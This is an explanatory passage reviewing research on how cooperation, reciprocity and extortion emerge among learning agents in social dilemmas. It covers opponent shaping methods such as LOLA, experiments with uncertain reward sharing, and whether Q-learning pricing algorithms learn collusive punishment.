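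A LOLA agent earns more than a selfish learner when they play each other, but the selfish learner would raise its own payoff by switching to LOLA. An agent that looks one step further ahead than LOLA gains no advantage against it. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against several older learning algorithms, including Q-learning, but none of those was designed to exploit it. Foerster and colleagues expect that an opponent that searches more broadly than gradient methods allow might find a way to exploit it.

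In the Coins game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's parameters from its moves, while selfish learners took coins regardless of colour. Each match paired two agents of the same kind. An agent that never took its partner's coins would have scored at least as well, so the results are evidence of cooperation but not of reciprocity.

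LOLA also assumes that the other player is a selfish learner that doesn't try to influence anyone, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt in return. LOLA can even push the players away from a stable outcome they have already reached. *LOQA* (2024), which presents another method of this kind, lists two attempted fixes. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and Stable Opponent Shaping blends LOLA with a variant that has stronger convergence guarantees.

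### Uncertainty about who benefits

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed the rewards during training but never rewarded reciprocity itself. Before each game, a program randomly sorted the agents into teams and set how much of one another's rewards teammates received. Agents saw a noisy version of these shares, and some saw them more clearly than others. After training, Baker tested the agents in the ordinary game, without reward sharing or noise.

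In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and its partner gains 4. Suppose an agent's reward is x times its partner's points plus (1 − x) times its own. Cooperating then increases its reward in a single round if 4x is greater than 2(1 − x), which means x must be above 1/3. Under Baker's sampling rules, two players form a team in half the games. For each teammate, x averages 1/2 and has a three-in-four chance of being above 1/3.

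Suppose the agent's own information is too noisy to use, but its partner knows its x and cooperates only when doing so gives the partner a higher reward in a single round.

| What the agent has seen | Chance they are a team | Agent's expected x | Best move in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.25 | Defect |
| Partner cooperated | 100% | 0.50 | Cooperate |
| Partner defected | 20% | 0.10 | Defect |

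The agent should copy its partner because the partner's move reveals whether they share rewards. An agent that knew its own x would have much less reason to watch its partner. The calculation fits Baker's finding that reciprocity emerged faster with more uncertainty, and that it never emerged when teammates shared rewards almost equally and everyone knew the teams.

Baker tested for reciprocity by pairing the agents with a partner that always cooperated and one that always defected. Agents trained under uncertainty defected more often against the defector and cooperated with copies of themselves. However, one of the experiments used a lenient standard. It counted an agent as reciprocal if, over ten rounds, it defected at least one more time against the defector than against the cooperator, whereas tit-for-tat would defect nine more times.

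In a harder test, three players took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. The agent under test sat out until the last round, when it met a partner it had watched but never played with. It usually matched how that partner had treated others. Agents trained selfishly or without uncertainty never learned to do this.

Baker then tested whether an agent would keep cooperating with a partner after seeing that partner play against an agent that always defected. In some runs the agent cooperated with its old partner up to 60% more than with the defector, but discrimination was far from perfect. It was much better when agents had also trained against older versions of one another.

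Reciprocity within a team can harm outsiders. In Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for two of its three agents, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. The other two had apparently formed an alliance and excluded it. Agents took millions of games to learn this and still did worse than agents trained in fixed teams.

### From exploitation to cooperation

LOLA looks one learning step ahead. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) instead train an agent over a long series of games, during which its partner updates its policy many times. Because the agent sees the whole series, it doesn't need access to the partner's parameters or learning rule to learn how its own behavior changes the partner.

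Giving each move the right credit is difficult. If the partner learns from batches of B games, retaliating in one game influences the partner's next update only about 1/B as much as retaliating in every game would. But that update changes the partner's play in all B games that follow, so a method that credits a move only with later rewards in its own game captures just 1/B of the benefit. Meulemans and colleagues instead credit each move with later rewards across the whole batch. They report cooperation in standard dilemmas and in a more complex game where cooperating takes many coordinated steps.

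They explain cooperation between such agents as a result of extortion. A learning-aware agent does best against a selfish learner by extorting it, which means rewarding its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

The same payoffs as before, with 2 points added to each, show how this could work. Suppose player A always defects after a defection and returns cooperation with probability q. A partner that gives in and always cooperates earns 2q − 1 a round, which is better than nothing if q is above 1/2, while A earns 2 − q. Now suppose A's partner is another extorter, B, which returns cooperation with probability 0.6. Each cooperative move by A may start a chain of replies, and A's expected net gain from the chain is

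$$\frac{2(0.6) - 1}{1 - 0.6q}.$$

| A's chance of returning cooperation (q) | A's payoff per round from a partner that gives in | A's gain from one cooperative move towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

A gains by returning cooperation less often when its partner gives in, but more reliably when its partner is another extorter, because each failure to reciprocate then ends a profitable exchange. If B adapts the same way, both end up playing tit-for-tat.

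### Adapting to a partner within one game

In this account, one player has to be a learner that others can exploit. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* shows that an agent can fill that role by adapting during a single game, while its network's weights stay fixed. The agents play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a partner with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. They are not told which kind of partner they face.

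Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection when they trained only with another learner, and also when they played the same mixture of partners but knew each partner's identity from the start. The second result suggests that a mixture of partners isn't enough and that the agents must also have a reason to work out whom they are playing.

The researchers then tested the steps separately. An agent trained against only the random partners learned to best-respond during the game, and a second agent trained against it learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorters together, and both became more cooperative, first within games and then through changes to their weights.

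The last two steps depended on the training method. With a method that plans using a learned model of the game, the extorter earned about 0.9 points a round, less than the 1 point from mutual cooperation. With a standard actor-critic method, it earned about 1.25. But with some random seeds, pairs of actor-critic extorters sometimes began to cooperate and then returned to mutual defection. The evidence that the final agents reciprocate is somewhat indirect. They defect heavily against random partners that don't behave like tit-for-tat, and cooperate with other learners. A more direct test would force one of two cooperating agents to defect and measure how the other responds.

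The paper argues that its results should apply to large language models, which already adapt to what they read and train on varied material. Its experiments don't test this, since they use small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units. The paper groups *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), which does study language models, with methods that, like Meulemans and colleagues' approach, train an agent across several of its partner's updates. If the theory holds for language models, a model that adapts readily to its partner in conversation could also be extorted by one trained to do so.

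### Learning to deal with reciprocators

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin and colleagues train a single agent to do well in a population that follows fixed rules, some of them reciprocal. The agent decides how much to give each player it meets and what to report about players who give to it.

Giving lowers the agent's reward immediately and raises it only later, when other players hear a good report and give more in return. Standard learning algorithms did not learn this connection and converged on giving almost nothing to anyone. In the main test, Lin and colleagues' agent, which calculates these delayed effects from its model of the other players, earned 99% of a benchmark based on full cooperation.

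This fell to 79% when each player gave to each of the others only once, which removed direct reciprocity. The agent still treated partners differently according to their reputations, but it sent the same report about everyone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma version, the agent learned a profitable response to partners that follow Stern Judging, which included exploiting some partners in good standing for the temptation payoff of 5.

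### Pricing algorithms

Punishment may also emerge between programs that set prices for competing firms. Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices, and forced one to undercut the other for one period. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) recounts that the rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. The experiment became a landmark for competition policy because this pattern resembles a price war among cartel members.

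High prices alone would not show collusion. Harrington's 2018 definition, which *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes, requires strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Game theorists also require the threat of punishment to be credible, meaning that the rival gains by carrying it out.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reviews two objections to treating the price cut as punishment. One is that the same pattern can come from rules that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes, even when the forced cut is unprofitable. A proper test would have to check every possible deviation by one firm. Researchers have done this with two prices but not with 15, where there are too many possibilities to list. The other objection is that prices can stay high without any punishment, because programs that learn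 together make correlated errors in their estimates.

Researchers may be able to test a given pair of trained programs without listing every deviation. If the rival's rule is fixed and depends only on the two latest prices, a firm faces an ordinary decision problem with 15 × 15 = 225 states. Standard methods can find its best reply from each state, including those that arise only after someone cheats. Doing this for both firms would show whether cheating is profitable and whether punishing is worthwhile.

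*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) defends the interpretation of the pattern as punishment. It finds the pattern in every simulation that reached equilibrium play, so it doesn't come from averaging over dissimilar runs. This may partly follow from selecting runs in equilibrium, because the tested deviation raises a firm's profit immediately and can be unprofitable overall only if something lowers that profit later. In about 20% of the simulations where deviating was profitable, firms still punished it, but too weakly to deter it, and further learning didn't strengthen the punishment.

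*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives a clearer example. Its Q-learning program learns a rule that rewards cooperation and answers a deviation with one period at the competitive price. The paper notes that Q-learning is too slow to learn such a rule in a live market, so a firm would have to train the program beforehand. It also cites evidence that companies use reinforcement learning to set prices, but according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, there is no evidence that Q-learning in particular is widespread.
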